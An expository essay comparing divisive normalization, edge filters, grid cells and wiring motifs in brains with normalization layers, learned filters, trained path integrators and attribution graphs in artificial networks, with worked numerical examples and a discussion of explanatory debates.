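If the mechanisms differ so much, a shared mechanism can't explain why normalization is widespread. Carandini and Heeger suggested that it is widespread because it benefits neural computation. The best-developed proposal is *redundancy reduction*, the idea that neurons waste capacity when several of them carry the same information.

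Neurons can be redundant even if their responses are uncorrelated. Suppose two neurons filter neighbouring parts of an image, and each output is a random sign multiplied by the same local contrast, which is either 1 or 10. If the signs are independent, the outputs have zero correlation. But their magnitudes are always equal, so if one output is −10, the other must be +10 or −10. Taking weighted sums of the outputs doesn't remove this redundancy, because the contrast still scales each sum. Dividing both outputs by the contrast, which a pool of neighbouring neurons can estimate, leaves two independent signs.

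Natural images have a milder version of this structure, since high-contrast regions tend to excite many filters at once. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli calculated how much weight each neighbour should have in the pool to make the outputs as independent as possible for natural images and sounds. The resulting model reproduced several known properties of neurons in V1 and the auditory nerve. This match is the kind of independent evidence an optimality explanation needs, because the weights came from the images and sounds instead of the neurons the model was meant to explain.

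Redundancy reduction also suggests that filters with similar preferences should suppress each other most, because they tend to be the most redundant. In the standard description of V1, however, a neuron's normalization pool covers all orientations about equally. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* trained a model to learn the pool from the responses of macaque neurons to natural images and found stronger normalization between similar orientations. *Normalization governs attentional modulation within human visual cortex* describes a similar preference in earlier work. The finding corrects the usual equation but supports redundancy reduction as an explanation of why neurons normalize. The learned model predicted the neurons' responses better than simpler models without normalization, though not quite as well as large image-recognition networks.

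Whether division is optimal depends on the statistics of the stimuli. There is a proof that divisive normalization maximizes the information a population carries when its inputs follow a multivariate Pareto distribution, but a different operation might do better with other inputs. The division in the two-filter example also removes all information about contrast, so an animal that needs to know the contrast must represent it elsewhere or normalize less completely.

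Researchers have proposed many other benefits. Normalization may help flies recognize an odour at different concentrations. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* also mentions keeping recurrent circuits stable, and *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* finds that very simple decision rules become nearly optimal in natural scenes once responses are normalized. These benefits are compatible, but they make the general explanation harder to test, because if one benefit turns out not to matter in some brain area, a defender can appeal to another.

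### Does the explanation need a mechanism?

In 2011 the philosopher David Kaplan proposed a test for explanatory models in neuroscience, the *model-to-mechanism mapping* requirement. Under this requirement, a model explains a phenomenon to the extent that its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities or organizational features of the mechanism that produces it, and its equations correspond to causal relations among them. *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex* (Plebe, 2018) describes the requirement as a guiding principle for judging models that are often incomplete. Models that aren't designed to correspond to the mechanism may predict its behaviour without explaining it.

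By this test, the same equation explains more in the fly than in V1, because much of the denominator in the fly corresponds to inhibitory connections that an experimenter can block. In V1, the sum may combine several processes, some of which are not inhibition, and s may not correspond to any particular part of the circuit.

In 2014 the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta objected that this test leaves out a distinct kind of explanation. If many mechanisms can perform normalization, a detailed description of one of them doesn't explain why neurons in so many systems normalize. An *efficient coding explanation* explains this by showing how normalization helps neurons carry information, given the signals they receive. Chirimuuta compares such explanations to optimality explanations in evolutionary biology and to minimal models like the idealized version of Fisher's argument.

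One of her examples is Olsen and colleagues' simulation of the fly's antennal lobe. It represented each neuron by a single number and included only 24 of about 50 neuron types, so it was far from realistic. But it showed that normalization makes the neurons' responses more independent and that a similar operation boosts weak responses, as efficient coding requires. Researchers would learn more about the fly by adding the missing biophysical detail, but this would not strengthen the argument from efficient coding.

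Chirimuuta seems right about the recurrence of normalization, which no description of a single mechanism could explain. But Kaplan's requirement fits better for explaining why a particular neuron responds less when a mask is present. Efficient coding doesn't predict whether a drug will abolish the suppression, and the answer differs between flies and mammals. An efficient coding explanation also needs a process that pushes neurons towards the efficient code, such as selection, development or learning, and calculating the code's benefit doesn't identify one.

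### One kind or several?

Philosophers use the term *multiple realization* for cases in which physically different mechanisms carry out the same function, and call categories defined by what their members do *functional kinds*. In 1992, Jaegwon Kim illustrated a standard worry about such kinds with jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Tests on a thousand pieces of jadeite wouldn't confirm a claim about all jade, because they would give no reason to expect the same result from nephrite. Normalization might similarly be one name for several unrelated processes.

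The flexibility of the equation makes this worry more serious. The fullest version that Carandini and Heeger give has separate weights for every neuron in the pool, a baseline and three exponents, and they recommend using as few of these parameters as possible. The saturating curve is particularly weak evidence that two systems are doing the same thing, because very different systems can produce it. Louie and Glimcher note that the curve for a neuron's response to contrast is analogous to the Michaelis–Menten equation for the speed of an enzyme-catalyzed reaction.

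The pool provides better evidence, because it allows one input to drive a neuron while another only suppresses it. It also leads to predictions that carry over from one system to another. Some neurons in a macaque's cortex combine vision with the sense of balance, and a signal from the less effective sense may excite such a neuron when it arrives alone but suppress it when the other sense is active. The same switch occurs in V1 with two striped patterns. However, researchers have to work out the effects of drugs, the delay before suppression and the tuning of the pool separately for each system. Classifying a circuit as normalization therefore helps predict how its responses depend on combinations of inputs, but is little help in predicting how to disrupt them.

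The kind is also useful only if some systems fall outside it, and human learning may be one that does. Suppose a person learns that two options are worth 20 and 80 points. Dividing by the total gives the better option a value of 80/100 = 0.8. *Range normalization* instead subtracts the worst value and divides by the difference between the best and the worst, which gives (80 − 20)/60 = 1. Adding a third option worth 50 lowers the divisive value to 80/150, or 0.53, but leaves the range value at 1. In 2023 Sophie Bavard and Stefano Palminteri designed a learning task that varied both the number of options and the range of their values. Participants' choices contradicted the divisive rule and supported the range rule. This doesn't refute the recordings from monkeys, which used a different task and measured neurons directly. But it shows that an effect of context on value isn't enough to establish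 division by a pool, since earlier experiments often couldn't distinguish the two rules.

Plebe criticizes more broadly the attempts to find one canonical account of the cortex. These attempts usually try to explain how a fairly uniform structure can support functions as different as vision, language and planning. Plebe concludes that all of them have failed because they concentrate on the mature cortex and neglect how inputs shape its circuits during development. The uniformity is also disputed. One early study counted about 110 neurons through the full thickness of the cortex at nearly every site it sampled, and about 270 in the primary visual cortex, but other researchers have reported that neuron density varies twofold or threefold between regions.

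This is a good objection to anyone who expects normalization to explain what makes the cortex special. Normalization can't explain that, if only because the retina and the fly's antennal lobe normalize too. But Plebe also describes a more modest use of "canonical", which means only that a computation recurs, and the evidence for normalization supports that claim fairly well. The neglect of development still makes the recurrence hard to explain, because nobody can say how strongly development pushes a brain towards normalization without knowing how the circuits form.

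### Normalization layers in artificial networks

Engineers have put similar operations into artificial networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, used *local response normalization*, which adds a constant to the summed squares of neighbouring units' outputs, raises the total to a power, and divides each unit's output by the result. Its designers reported that this lowered error rates by more than one percentage point. Two years later, the designers of VGG, another image classifier, found no benefit and left the operation out of their main models.

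Transformers use *LayerNorm* or a simpler version, *RMSNorm*. Both act separately on each token's list of numbers. For a list of C numbers, RMSNorm computes

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(ε + (1/C) Σ xₖ²)

where ε is a very small constant, and then multiplies each result by a learned scale. LayerNorm also subtracts the list's average first and adds a learned offset at the end. Leaving out the learned scale, squaring both sides and dividing by C gives

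yᵢ²/C = xᵢ² / (Cε + Σ xₖ²)

which is the normalization equation with n = 2 and s² = Cε. The list (3, 4, 0, 0) becomes (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), and so does (30, 40, 0, 0), apart from a tiny effect of ε. In V1, s is large enough for contrast to keep affecting the response, while RMSNorm removes almost all information about the overall size of the list.

The resemblance can't count as evidence that brains and trained networks converge on the same solution, because designers chose the operation and training did not discover it. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek all use RMSNorm. One advantage of artificial networks over brains is that researchers can remove the operation and see what happens.

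### Replacing the pool

Zhu and colleagues plotted the outputs of trained LayerNorm layers against their inputs and found that the points in deeper layers often formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the points lay on the curve's nearly straight middle section, while the layer squashed the extreme values. They therefore replaced each normalization layer with *Dynamic Tanh*, tanh(αx), keeping the usual learned scale and offset. Here tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1, and α is a learned number. Dynamic Tanh has no pool, so if αx is 1, tanh(αx) is 0.76 whatever the other inputs are. In terms of V1, Dynamic Tanh reproduces saturation but not cross-orientation suppression.

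Other experiments remove normalization after training. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for the smallest GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed average, which made the layer a linear operation with no pool or squashing.

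| Model | Change | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B, an image classifier | Dynamic Tanh from the start of training | 82.5% accuracy, compared with 82.3% with LayerNorm |
| LLaMA 70B, a language model | Dynamic Tanh from the start of training | Training loss of 1.45, the same as with RMSNorm |
| ViT-B | Only the learned α, without tanh | Accuracy reached 61.0%, then training failed |
| GPT-2 XL | Fixed divisor, introduced after training | Loss of 2.399 on filtered text, compared with 2.374 for the original |

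These results show that a transformer doesn't need a pool to reach normal performance. But Dynamic Tanh is still somewhat related to the normalization it replaces. If all but one of the numbers in a token's list stay fixed, RMSNorm is also an S-shaped function of the remaining number, because a very large value dominates its own denominator. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives Dynamic Tanh from RMSNorm by separating the numbers in a related way. Zhu and colleagues also found that α stayed close to 1 divided by the standard deviation of the layer's inputs throughout training, so the network was in effect learning one typical scale for all tokens instead of calculating a new one for each.

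*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reports a search through many alternative functions, in which one based on another S-shaped curve outperformed both LayerNorm and Dynamic Tanh. But replacing normalization with these functions can make training more delicate. Zhu and colleagues had to tune the starting value of α for language models, and Dynamic Tanh did not work well as a replacement for batch normalization, an older method that pools across training examples, in classic image networks. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) offers a possible reason. Gradients grow faster from layer to layer with tanh-like functions than with LayerNorm, which could make training more sensitive to its settings.

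Squashing isn't strictly necessary either. Zhu and colleagues also tested a method that instead limits the size of the network's weights during training, and ViT-B reached 82.5% with it. The network seems to require some way of keeping its numbers within a workable range. Pooled division, squashing and limits on the weights can all do this, so stabilization is itself multiply realized.

### What removal breaks

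The GPT-2 experiments don't show that these models could have been trained without LayerNorm, because they were all trained with it. Removing all the LayerNorm layers at once damaged the model beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues removed them one at a time and let the model adjust before removing the next. The loss stayed slightly higher than in models that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm, and training for longer didn't close the gap.

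One drawback of removing LayerNorm is that the models become overconfident. Language models contain a few *confidence neurons*, which add a large amount to the residual stream while changing the scores of all possible next tokens about equally. This addition increases LayerNorm's divisor, which shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose two tokens have scores that differ by 2, so the softmax gives the higher one a probability of 0.88. If a confidence neuron doubles the divisor, the difference shrinks to 1 and the probability falls to 0.73.

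A confidence neuron therefore works much like a mask in V1, since it suppresses other signals through the denominator without competing with them directly. Removing the information carried by any of three such neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The designers built the division into the model, but this use of it arose during training.

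The pool may also protect a model from unusual inputs. On unfiltered text, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 without LayerNorm and 2.4 with it, but the median loss was nearly the same. Baroni and colleagues suggest that the model without LayerNorm raised its average loss by being extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences.

*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) identifies a separate role for the final normalization layer. Once a model ranks the correct token first, it can lower its loss further by scaling up all its scores, and without normalization the scores keep growing. The final normalization layer prevents this by fixing the overall scale. A loss term that penalizes departures from a set scale can also prevent this growth, so a change to the training objective can replace part of the architecture.

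Pooled division may have spread in the brain because it reduces redundancy or has one of the other proposed benefits. These experiments can't test that idea because the designers always either supplied the pool or replaced it with something else that kept training stable. A more relevant experiment would be to train networks without normalization layers on inputs whose overall scale varies, as contrast does in natural images, and check whether they learn to perform pooled division with their other parts.

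## Edge filters and grid cells: representations derived from an optimum

Image networks learn *edge filters* during training, whereas normalization layers are built in. The visual cortex has edge filters too. Some researchers have made a similar claim about *grid cells*, neurons that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Theorists have tried to derive both as solutions to optimization problems.

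### A cheap code for natural images

A filter is a small grid of weights laid over a patch of an image. Its response is the sum of each pixel's brightness times the weight over that pixel. An edge filter has a strip of positive weights beside a strip of negative ones, so it responds most to an edge at one position and angle. Many neurons in V1 respond in much the same way.

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, split most efficient-coding theories into two parts. One part measures how good the code is, and the other limits what it costs. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field combined the two in a method called *sparse coding*:

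total cost = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Here I is the patch, φᵢ is one of a set of patterns, and aᵢ is how strongly the code uses that pattern. The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, and λ sets its weight. (Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, of which the absolute value is the simplest.)

Suppose a patch has only four pixels in a row, with brightness measured relative to the average. One possible code uses a separate pattern for each pixel. Another uses four striped patterns: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Both codes can reproduce any patch exactly, so they differ only in total activity:

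| Patch | Activity with single pixels | Activity with striped patterns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, −2, −2), an edge | 8 | 4 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0), a dot | 4 | 8 |

The cheaper code depends on whether the images contain more edges or more dots.

Olshausen and Field used patches from photographs of natural scenes. For each patch, their program found the activities that minimized the objective function, then adjusted the patterns slightly to lower its value further. The patterns began as random noise and ended as small edge-like patterns at many positions, angles and sizes. Principal component analysis, an older method, finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between patches, with no penalty for activity. These patterns spread over the whole patch, unlike the filters in V1.

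### Several objectives, one kind of filter

In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters with *independent component analysis*, a method for finding filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. The image classifier AlexNet also learned edge filters in its first layer, along with some that detect colour, although it was trained only to name the object in the picture.

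These three results support efficient coding less than three independent confirmations would. Independent component analysis, in the form that finds edge filters, is mathematically a special case of sparse coding with no reconstruction error and as many patterns as pixels. The classifier is more independent, but it was not trained to save activity or to reconstruct its input. All three methods use natural images, and the simplest explanation is that edges are so prominent in those images that many objectives lead to edge filters. If so, finding edge filters in the brain is only weak evidence about which objective the brain optimizes.

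Changing the images tests this explanation. When Olshausen and Field trained their program on artificial images of scattered bright pixels, it learned single pixels, and when the images consisted of a few overlapping stripe patterns, it learned the stripes. The method evidently doesn't produce localized edges from every kind of image. Mathematically, it also shouldn't be expected to produce them from random images that have the same average correlations between pixels as natural images but no other structure in common with them. Once those correlations are removed, every filter's output has the same bell-shaped distribution, so the activity penalty doesn't favor any filter over another.

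Kittens that wear goggles restricting them mostly to one orientation develop an excess of neurons tuned to it. In 2011 Andrew Saxe and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on similarly altered images and found that the learned filters shifted in the same way as the kittens' neurons. This is good evidence that the filters depend on the data, but because several algorithms reproduced the shift, we can't tell from it which one the cortex uses.

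Changing the constraints is a better way to distinguish the objectives. Yan Karklin and Eero Simoncelli, also in 2011, kept the natural images and optimized model neurons to transmit as much information as possible. The best filters were oriented edges when there was no noise, but with realistic noise and a penalty on firing they were round, with a centre and an opposing surround, like those of neurons in the retina. Explaining edge filters as optimal therefore requires explaining why V1 should work under the first conditions and the retina under the second.

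### Why a hexagonal lattice might be a good code

Grid cells, in the medial entorhinal cortex, fire when an animal stands at any point of a hexagonal lattice. They are grouped into *modules*: cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and different modules have lattices of different scales. Place cells, in the neighbouring hippocampus, instead fire at one or several seemingly random places.

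The activity of one cell in a module doesn't identify which of its many firing points the animal has reached, but the combined activity of several modules can. Suppose an arena has 256 squares. A simple place code needs 256 cells, one for each square. Four modules of four cells each need only 16 cells in total, because the coarsest module can indicate a quarter of the arena, the next a quarter of that quarter, and so on down to a single square.

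In 2012 Alexander Mathis and colleagues showed that, when neurons are noisy, a grid code with well-chosen scales can locate an animal more precisely than the best place code with the same number of cells. Scales nested like those in the example gave the best resolution, but covering the largest possible range required scales that don't fit evenly into one another. The best ratio between scales therefore depends on whether resolution or range matters more.

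Xue-Xin Wei and colleagues derived a fixed ratio in 2015 by asking which nested code uses the fewest cells. If each module's scale is smaller than the last by a factor *r*, each module has to distinguish about *r*² parts of the area that the previous one left open, so it needs cells in proportion to *r*². Improving the resolution by a factor *R* takes ln *R*/ln *r* modules. The total number of cells is therefore proportional to

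*r*² × ln *R* / ln *r*

Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives ln *r* = ½, or *r* = √*e* ≈ 1.65. Wei and colleagues predicted ratios of 1.4 to 1.7 for more realistic neurons. The ratios in real animals range from about 1.2 to 1.5.

| Ratio *r* | Cells needed, relative to the best ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1.45 |
| 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 1.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.51 |

The match is fairly good, but the simple version of the argument rules out few ratios. Any ratio between 1.4 and 2 requires at most 7% more cells than the best one, and so small a difference may barely affect selection.

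Minimising the number of cells also favours a hexagonal lattice over a square one. For the same distance between neighbouring firing points, the hexagonal lattice's repeating unit has 13% less area, so a module needs about 13% fewer cells to cover it.

These arguments compare periodic codes with each other, so they don't show that a code for position should be periodic at all. Dorrell and Whittington describe a proof by Sengupta and colleagues that place cells are the best code under one natural measure of quality, if the number of neurons is unlimited and firing rates can't be negative.

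### Networks that track their own position

An animal can track its position by adding up its own movements, which is called *path integration*. From 2018, several teams trained *recurrent networks*, which feed their activity back into themselves at each step, to do this from velocity signals alone. Andrea Banino and colleagues reported that grid-like units emerge in a generic network trained on the task, and Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei also reported grid-like units. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) proposed a mathematical explanation for why the grid patterns form in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. Their later paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reports that networks trained to path integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if the units' firing can't be negative.

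If that were generally true, the task would explain the representation. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs, training methods and seeds. Each network received a starting position and a series of velocities in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. A network passed if its average error was below 10 centimetres, and counted as possibly grid-like if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal firing. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had a grid-like unit. Even this share probably overstates how often grids emerge, because the team concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced them.

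The result depended on how the network's output had to encode position. Grids appeared when the target was the activity of simulated place cells with a ring of inhibition around each firing field, made by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one. They did not appear when the target was Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, or the activity of simulated place cells with simple bell-shaped fields.

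Any pattern across the arena is a sum of waves of different lengths. To show what the ring does, the table gives the calculated strength of each wavelength in a narrow bump 12 centimetres wide, before and after subtracting a second bump that is twice as wide and has the same total.

| Wavelength | Simple bump | Bump minus wide bump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform (no wave) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 240 cm | 0.95 | 0.13 |
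| 120 cm | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 80 cm | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 40 cm | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The simple bump's strongest component is constant across space, but the subtracted version is strongest at wavelengths near 80 centimetres. A network with limited capacity reduces its error most by representing the strongest components, so the subtracted version favours responses that repeat about every 80 centimetres.

Adding three such waves at 60-degree angles produces a hexagonal pattern. The sum reaches 3 where the three crests meet and never falls below −1.5. Adding two waves at right angles produces a square lattice that ranges from −2 to 2. A network has to add a constant to keep firing non-negative, and at equal variance the square pattern needs a constant about 1.6 times as large as the hexagonal one does.

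This explains why the hexagons form, but the explanation doesn't involve path integration. In the calculation, doubling the width of the bumps doubles the preferred wavelength. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the grid scale in trained networks also rose with the width the programmer chose. Almost every network developed only one scale, so the models couldn't predict the ratio of grid scales between modules either. When the team gave the simulated place cells several fields of various sizes, as real ones have, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

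Subtracting a wide bump wasn't always enough to produce good grids. Schaeffer and colleagues also varied the heights of the two bumps within the range where grids are theoretically possible. In one dense search, only one of 1,086 runs did better than the standard target, and two runs with the same settings but different seeds produced poor grids.

### The reply, and the reply to that

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results fit their earlier theory, because hexagonal grids emerge robustly where the theory predicts them and not elsewhere.

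Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, disputed both halves. They found that many networks inside the predicted range still lacked grids, and that making firing non-negative raised the scores for square lattices even more than those for hexagonal ones. The two groups also disagreed about how sensitive the result was to bump width. Sorscher's group had shown robust grids for widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer's had searched from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that small changes could remove the grids. Repeating the search with networks as large as those of Sorscher's group gave the same result.

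The two groups also disagreed about simple bumps without a ring. Sorscher's group released code that produced square lattices from them, but the code used a different architecture that randomly switched off half the relevant units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices vanished when they reduced this random switching or changed the learning rate, while path integration stayed accurate.

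The strongest evidence against the original claim came from Sorscher's own group, which had shown that a network with no velocity input could develop grids if it was trained to reproduce the same targets. In these models, then, path integration is neither sufficient nor necessary for hexagonal firing.

Sensitivity to settings is a weaker objection because, as Dorrell and Whittington point out, the brain could use the settings that work. They regard the inhibitory ring as a much more serious problem, since it is vital to the theory and experimenters haven't observed it in place cells. That seems right, because an optimum that exists only under narrow conditions can still explain a representation, but only if the animal meets those conditions.

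Networks with this problem can still fit brain data well. An earlier study used networks of this kind to predict the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex, and they did almost as well as recordings from other mice. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such networks score well partly because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. Their evidence is a correlation across architectures, which they call preliminary.

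### What path integration does explain

Path integration may still account for how grid cells fit together. When an animal steps north, the network has to switch from the place cell for its current spot to the one for the next spot north. This is easy to wire but requires a cell for every spot. Cells with several scattered fields could cover a larger area, but then one active cell and a direction wouldn't determine which cell to activate next.

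A grid module avoids this difficulty. Its cells share one lattice, so a step north shifts activity from a given cell to the same neighbour wherever the animal is. According to Dorrell and Whittington, efficient-coding models that leave out path integration produce cells whose lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which real modules don't show. When the network also has to path integrate, the lattices line up.

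Their review concludes that three ingredients together yield most of what experimenters see:

- The code must support path integration, which gives cells in a module the same lattice.
- It must make positions easy to tell apart for a nonlinear decoder, one that can do more than take weighted sums. Without this, a model typically produces a single module.
- Firing must be non-negative and cheap.

The derivation doesn't yet produce cells that fire on a lattice only when the animal faces a particular direction. Older models with hand-designed connections do include such cells, and later measurements of connections in the entorhinal cortex matched the models' wiring. These models also predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep their relationship to each other in new environments, which experiments confirmed. No one has yet obtained comparable predictions from the trained networks in the dispute.

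Reviewers for the journal *eLife* objected that Dorrell and Whittington's review overstated the experimental link between grid cells and path integration, and the two agreed to tone it down. One reviewer noted that lattices within a real module differ slightly in angle and spacing, so perfect alignment may be the wrong target. Another argued that researchers who search simultaneously for the function of grid cells and the settings that produce them will tend to confirm whatever function they started with. Dorrell and Whittington replied that every theory of this kind has settings and that its claims hold only within those settings. But the reviewer's concern remains unless someone can measure the settings independently.

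### Two ways to remember a number

Even when everyone agrees on the task and the target, a network may have very different solutions available. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, studied a task so simple that they could analyse many of its solutions. A network receives one number and has to output it after a delay τ. The activity x of its units follows

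dx/dt = −x + Wx + input

so each unit's activity decays unless the recurrent weights W sustain it. Nothing constrains the output before or after the end of the delay.

If the only aim is to keep the weights small, the best solution is a single pattern of activity that sustains itself almost without decay. If the aim is instead to keep total activity low, the best solutions resemble a long chain. The number starts as a barely detectable signal, and each unit amplifies it for the next, so that it reaches full size only when the output is due. Here are the costs of simple versions of both for τ = 10, where time is measured in units of a neuron's own decay time:

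| | One self-sustaining unit | Chain of 100 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of squared recurrent weights | 0.9 | More than 18,000 |
| Total activity | 27 | About 0.3 |
| Sensitivity to noise | 10 | At least 300 |

The last row follows from a general limit proved by Qian and Pehlevan, that total activity multiplied by sensitivity to noise can't be less than τ², which is 100 here. The limit holds because, if each unit's activity is multiplied by the effect that a small push to that unit would have on the final output, the products add up to 1 throughout the delay for a remembered value of 1. A network that stores the number in very faint activity must therefore be very sensitive to small pushes, including random ones.

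Ordinary training tends to produce the self-sustaining solution. Qian and Pehlevan show that gradient descent from small starting weights reaches it without any explicit penalty on weights. So even if the networks trained from every seed developed persistent activity, that wouldn't show that memory requires persistent activity.

The conflict also appeared in more realistic nonlinear networks. Networks pushed toward small weights stored each value as a stable state. When networks were pushed strongly enough toward low activity, the stable states vanished, and the networks relied on a precisely timed burst of activity.

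Qian and Pehlevan then compared such networks with recordings from a mouse's motor cortex during a delayed movement. Networks at both extremes predicted the later part of the response poorly. Networks trained with noise and an intermediate pressure for low activity matched the recordings best. They also reproduced an odd feature of the cortex, in which faint patterns of activity have an unusually strong influence on the mouse's choice. The comparison is suggestive, but Qian and Pehlevan chose the balance of pressures by seeing which one fitted, and they don't say how a brain would learn the more complicated wiring.

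### What has to be added to the task

Schaeffer and colleagues give a general reason why the task alone is rarely enough to explain a representation. Different objectives can share a solution, as edge filters show, so a match with the brain doesn't reveal the brain's objective. One objective can also have many solutions, as the memory task does, so knowing the objective isn't enough to predict what single neurons will do. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the task to determine the behaviour of single units only where its demands overwhelm every other constraint.

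Whittington and Dorrell (2026) are more optimistic. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, they argue that a few biological facts, chiefly non-negative firing and limited energy, often narrow the possible solutions enough to predict how single neurons respond. If two neurons must represent two independent quantities, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, each neuron could carry one quantity or a mixture of both. The two codes would use the same energy if firing could be negative. But with non-negative firing, each neuron needs a baseline high enough to keep its lowest value at zero. The mixed code has larger extremes, so it needs a higher baseline and uses 75% more energy (an average squared activity of 4.67 instead of 2.67).

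The advantage also depends on the data. If the pairs of values filled a disc instead of a square, every mixture would have the same extremes and the advantage would disappear. So even here, non-negative firing explains separate neurons only for some inputs. Whittington and Dorrell say their thesis is far from substantiated, particularly in areas such as vision, where researchers often don't know what the task is.

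To explain a representation by its task, we therefore also have to specify the inputs, the form the output must take, the penalties and noise the system faces, and the process that picks among the remaining solutions. For grid cells, researchers assumed a form of output that the brain doesn't seem to use, and that assumption contributed more to producing the lattice than the task did.

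## Wiring patterns and recurring circuits in trained networks

The dispute over grid cells was about what single units respond to. Researchers have also looked for recurring patterns in how units in trained networks connect, and some have used methods that biologists use on gene networks.

### Motifs in vision networks

Olah and colleagues noticed several recurring wiring patterns in InceptionV1, an image classifier. In one, which they called *equivariance*, a family of units detects the same feature at different angles, and each unit's connections are rotated to match its angle. For example, earlier detectors for similar angles excite a curve detector, and those for opposite angles inhibit it. The detector for a curve rotated by 90 degrees has roughly the same connections, also rotated by 90 degrees, so a researcher who understands one detector in the family largely understands the rest.

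In another pattern, a network processes cases separately and then takes their union. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other. Later units combine the two pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

InceptionV1's architecture applies the same filters at every position in an image, but it doesn't require the network to learn rotated or mirrored copies of a filter. The training data are a more likely explanation for both patterns, since photographs contain edges at all angles and dogs facing both ways. If so, a network trained only on left-facing dogs should not develop a separate pathway for right-facing ones. The copies are also only approximate, and some families lack an expected member.

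### Feed-forward loops in attribution graphs

For language models, the nearest equivalent of a gene network's wiring diagram is an *attribution graph*, which describes how a model arrived at its output for one prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes such graphs as tracing paths from features to outputs in a *local replacement model*. Researchers typically build one as follows:

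- They train a substitute for each MLP that approximates its output with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.
- They run the prompt and hold the attention weights and the normalization divisors at the values they took.
- With those values fixed, each active feature contributes a definite amount to every later feature it reaches. If a feature's activation is 3 and its connection to a later feature has strength 0.5, it contributes 1.5.
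- They draw these contributions as arrows between features, input tokens and possible outputs, and remove the weak ones.

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas raised the probability of "Austin" both directly and through other features that promote saying "Austin". The team noted that paths of different lengths often connect the same two nodes, a pattern known in Alon's taxonomy as a coherent feed-forward loop.

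The description fits the wiring, but that is no reason to expect the loop to function as it does in bacteria, where the delay comes from the time a protein takes to accumulate. An attribution graph covers a single pass through the model's layers, during which nothing accumulates in this way. The remark also came from inspecting individual graphs, so it doesn't establish whether such loops are more common than expected by chance.

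### How layers change the expected count

Arrows in an attribution graph run only from earlier steps of the computation to later ones. This makes three-node cycles impossible and changes how many feed-forward loops to expect by chance. Three nodes form a feed-forward loop if all three forward arrows between them exist. If 100 nodes are in a fixed order and each has a 0.1 chance of sending an arrow to any given later node, there are 161,700 ways to choose three nodes, so the expected number of loops is 161,700 × 0.1³, or about 162.

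A null model that keeps the same density but ignores the order allows arrows in both directions, so each possible arrow exists with probability 0.05. Three nodes can form a feed-forward loop in six ways and a cycle in two. Across the 161,700 sets of three nodes, the expected numbers are 161,700 × 6 × 0.05³ ≈ 121 feed-forward loops and 161,700 × 2 × 0.05³ ≈ 40 cycles.

| Random graph with about 495 arrows | Feed-forward loops | Three-node cycles |
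| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrows run only forwards | 162 | 0 |
| Order ignored | 121 | 40 |
| Order ignored, but each node keeps its in-degree and out-degree | about 140 | about 11 |

The order alone produces the surplus of feed-forward loops and the shortage of cycles, without any training or selection. Compared with the second row, the ordered graph would have a Z-score of roughly 3.5 for feed-forward loops, close to the 3.7 that Milo and colleagues published for the worm. The standard shuffle fixes the degrees, which corrects for only part of the order's effect. It helps because early nodes have many outgoing arrows and late nodes have many incoming ones, so the degrees retain some information about the order.

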